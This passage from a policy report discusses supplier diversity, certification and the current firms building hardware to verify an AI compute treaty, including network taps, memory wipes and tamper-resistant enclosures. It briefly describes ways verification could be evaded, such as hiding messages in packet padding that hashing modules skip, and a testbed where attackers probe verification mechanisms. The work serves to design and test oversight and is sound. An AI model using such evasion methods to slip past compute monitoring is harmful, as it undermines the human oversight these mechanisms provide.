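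The specification can also be wrong. Network equipment adds meaningless padding to very short packets, and researchers have shown how to hide messages in it. If the specification told makers to leave the padding out of the hash, modules from three excellent companies would all miss the same hidden message, and their reports would agree.

Cankaya advises building redundant devices from separately sourced parts, with little common code or architecture. This is difficult because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors. Link-hashing modules could use ordinary reprogrammable chips instead, but two American companies, AMD and Altera, dominate that market. The 2017 flaw in Infineon's security chips shows the risk of sharing components. It came from a shared software library and affected identity cards and laptops sold under many different brands.

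Existing certification schemes examine one product at a time, so three certified modules could contain the same chip without anyone noticing. A treaty certificate should list each module's foundry, main chips and code libraries, and operators should have to choose modules with as little overlap as possible. A laboratory could also give all the certified modules the same difficult traffic and count how often they fail together. Reducing the overlap in code would slow the entry of new suppliers, because shared open-source code is one of the things that would help them start quickly.

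### What happened in markets that already certify

Certified security products give mixed evidence about whether newcomers benefit.

FIPS validation is open to companies from any country, but the market for hardware security modules (HSMs) still became concentrated. When the French company Thales bought Gemalto in 2019, competition authorities in Europe and the United States made Thales sell its own general-purpose HSM business, because the two companies were leading rivals. Petrie and Aarne found only two sellers of Level 4 modules, IBM and Private Machines.

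Factors other than certification also contribute to this. Companies that store their most valuable keys in one maker's HSM have other reasons not to switch, and tamper-responsive hardware is difficult to build. Certification probably lets qualified firms enter the market but does little to increase their number. If so, a treaty that required Level 4 enclosures would probably have few suppliers to choose from.

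The supply of smart-card chips is also concentrated. Infineon, NXP, Samsung and STMicroelectronics have long been the main suppliers outside China. Like the larger supplier in the cost table, they can spread the cost of repeated high-level evaluations over an enormous number of chips. A newcomer has to pass similar attack tests before it has comparable sales.

The TPM market is more encouraging. Infineon, STMicroelectronics, Taiwan's Nuvoton and China's Nationz all sell TPMs that follow the same published specification, so a computer maker can choose among them without rewriting its software. Newcomers still try to enter. The Quantum Insider's *SECQAI Tapes Out CHERI TPM with Post-Quantum Cryptography for Secure Computation* (2025) reports that SECQAI had finished designing a TPM with the new American post-quantum algorithms and sent it for manufacture. The company says it worked closely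 with large equipment makers, which suggests it wanted to secure customers before the chip existed.

The common interface seems to have helped this competition at least as much as the certificates did. But it also made it easier for chip vendors to build TPM functions into their own processors, as Intel and AMD now do. Windows 11 accepts these in place of a separate chip, so many computers no longer need one from an independent maker. Accelerator vendors could do the same with verification modules. To keep outside suppliers in business, the treaty parties could require at least two of every three modules to come from firms unconnected to the chip vendor. This would create demand for independent products, which certification cannot do.

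### Who builds verification hardware now

The independent developers are few and mostly small. One of them, the hardware engineering firm Amodo Design, is building a pilot system on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. The system records traffic with network taps and repeats some of the declared computations to check that the results match. Amodo is also working on packet hashing and power measurement.

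One of Amodo's projects shows how much an outsider can check without the chip vendor's help. To check that a server holds no hidden data, the verifier makes the prover fill its memory with data generated from a random starting value, then asks for the contents of random locations, leaving the prover no time to recompute them. samdorey's *Memory Wipes* estimates that wiping one tray of Nvidia's GB200 system this way would take 43 minutes, or about 24 hours including the disks. The team developed the method on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobbyist computer, and on ordinary H200s. But Nvidia's drivers have to stay in memory during the wipe, so a small part of the server remains unchecked.

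Amodo has also built a prototype that uses programmable network cards to limit how much data can leave a server tray. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments in which such limits distinguished training from inference (running a finished model). This supports the case for starting with the network card, since a firm other than the chip vendor has already programmed one to perform a function useful for verification.

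Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs racks of H100 servers as a testbed where a government-funded team attacks verification mechanisms. The attackers control the test plan and publish their results, including the failures. A certification laboratory could learn a lot from this arrangement, and suppliers could find flaws on the testbed before paying for a formal evaluation.

TamperSec makes the other half of a flexHEG device, the secure enclosure. In a recruitment post, jonathan h describes its product as protection against physical changes to AI chips, including attempts to disable their governance mechanisms. The company was hiring two engineers and someone to develop the business, so it was evidently still at an early stage. The Dutch start-up Fortaegis planned to produce a security gateway and a hardware security product first, then a chip in 2027. It had raised $10 million and was seeking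 another $10 million, according to IO+'s *Dutch startup Fortaegis reinvents AI chip security*.

Larger companies already sell some of the necessary parts. The Frankfurt stock exchange used 60 devices from the American network company Arista to copy and timestamp its traffic. Such firms could become module suppliers fairly quickly because they have factories and customers. But their existing products are designed for network owners who want an accurate record, and a prover might not want one.

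None of these companies appears to sell a certified verification module, and progress has been slower than it could have been. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) thought that a team could design and test one retrofittable version of flexHEG in less than two years. Seventeen months later, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) listed flexHEG and on-chip measurement as mechanisms that still needed research and development. A supplier that started in January 2027, spent two years on design and then waited almost two more for certification would begin selling in late 2030.

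Ammann and Dalrymple argue in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* that companies are unlikely to develop this technology unprompted, because none has the right mix of skills, money and incentives. They propose a three-year public programme, costing about $30 million, to produce a working prototype and open specifications that industry could build to. On the assumptions in the cost table, a similar sum would support six suppliers through certification and the wait for sales.

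Public money for research would not give those suppliers customers. A firm that began certification today would be betting millions of dollars that two governments will sign a treaty and then choose rules that its module can check. The governments could reduce that risk by promising to buy a fixed number of modules from each firm that passes. They would cancel the order only if they failed to agree on a treaty by a set date, and could then pay the firm's certification costs instead.
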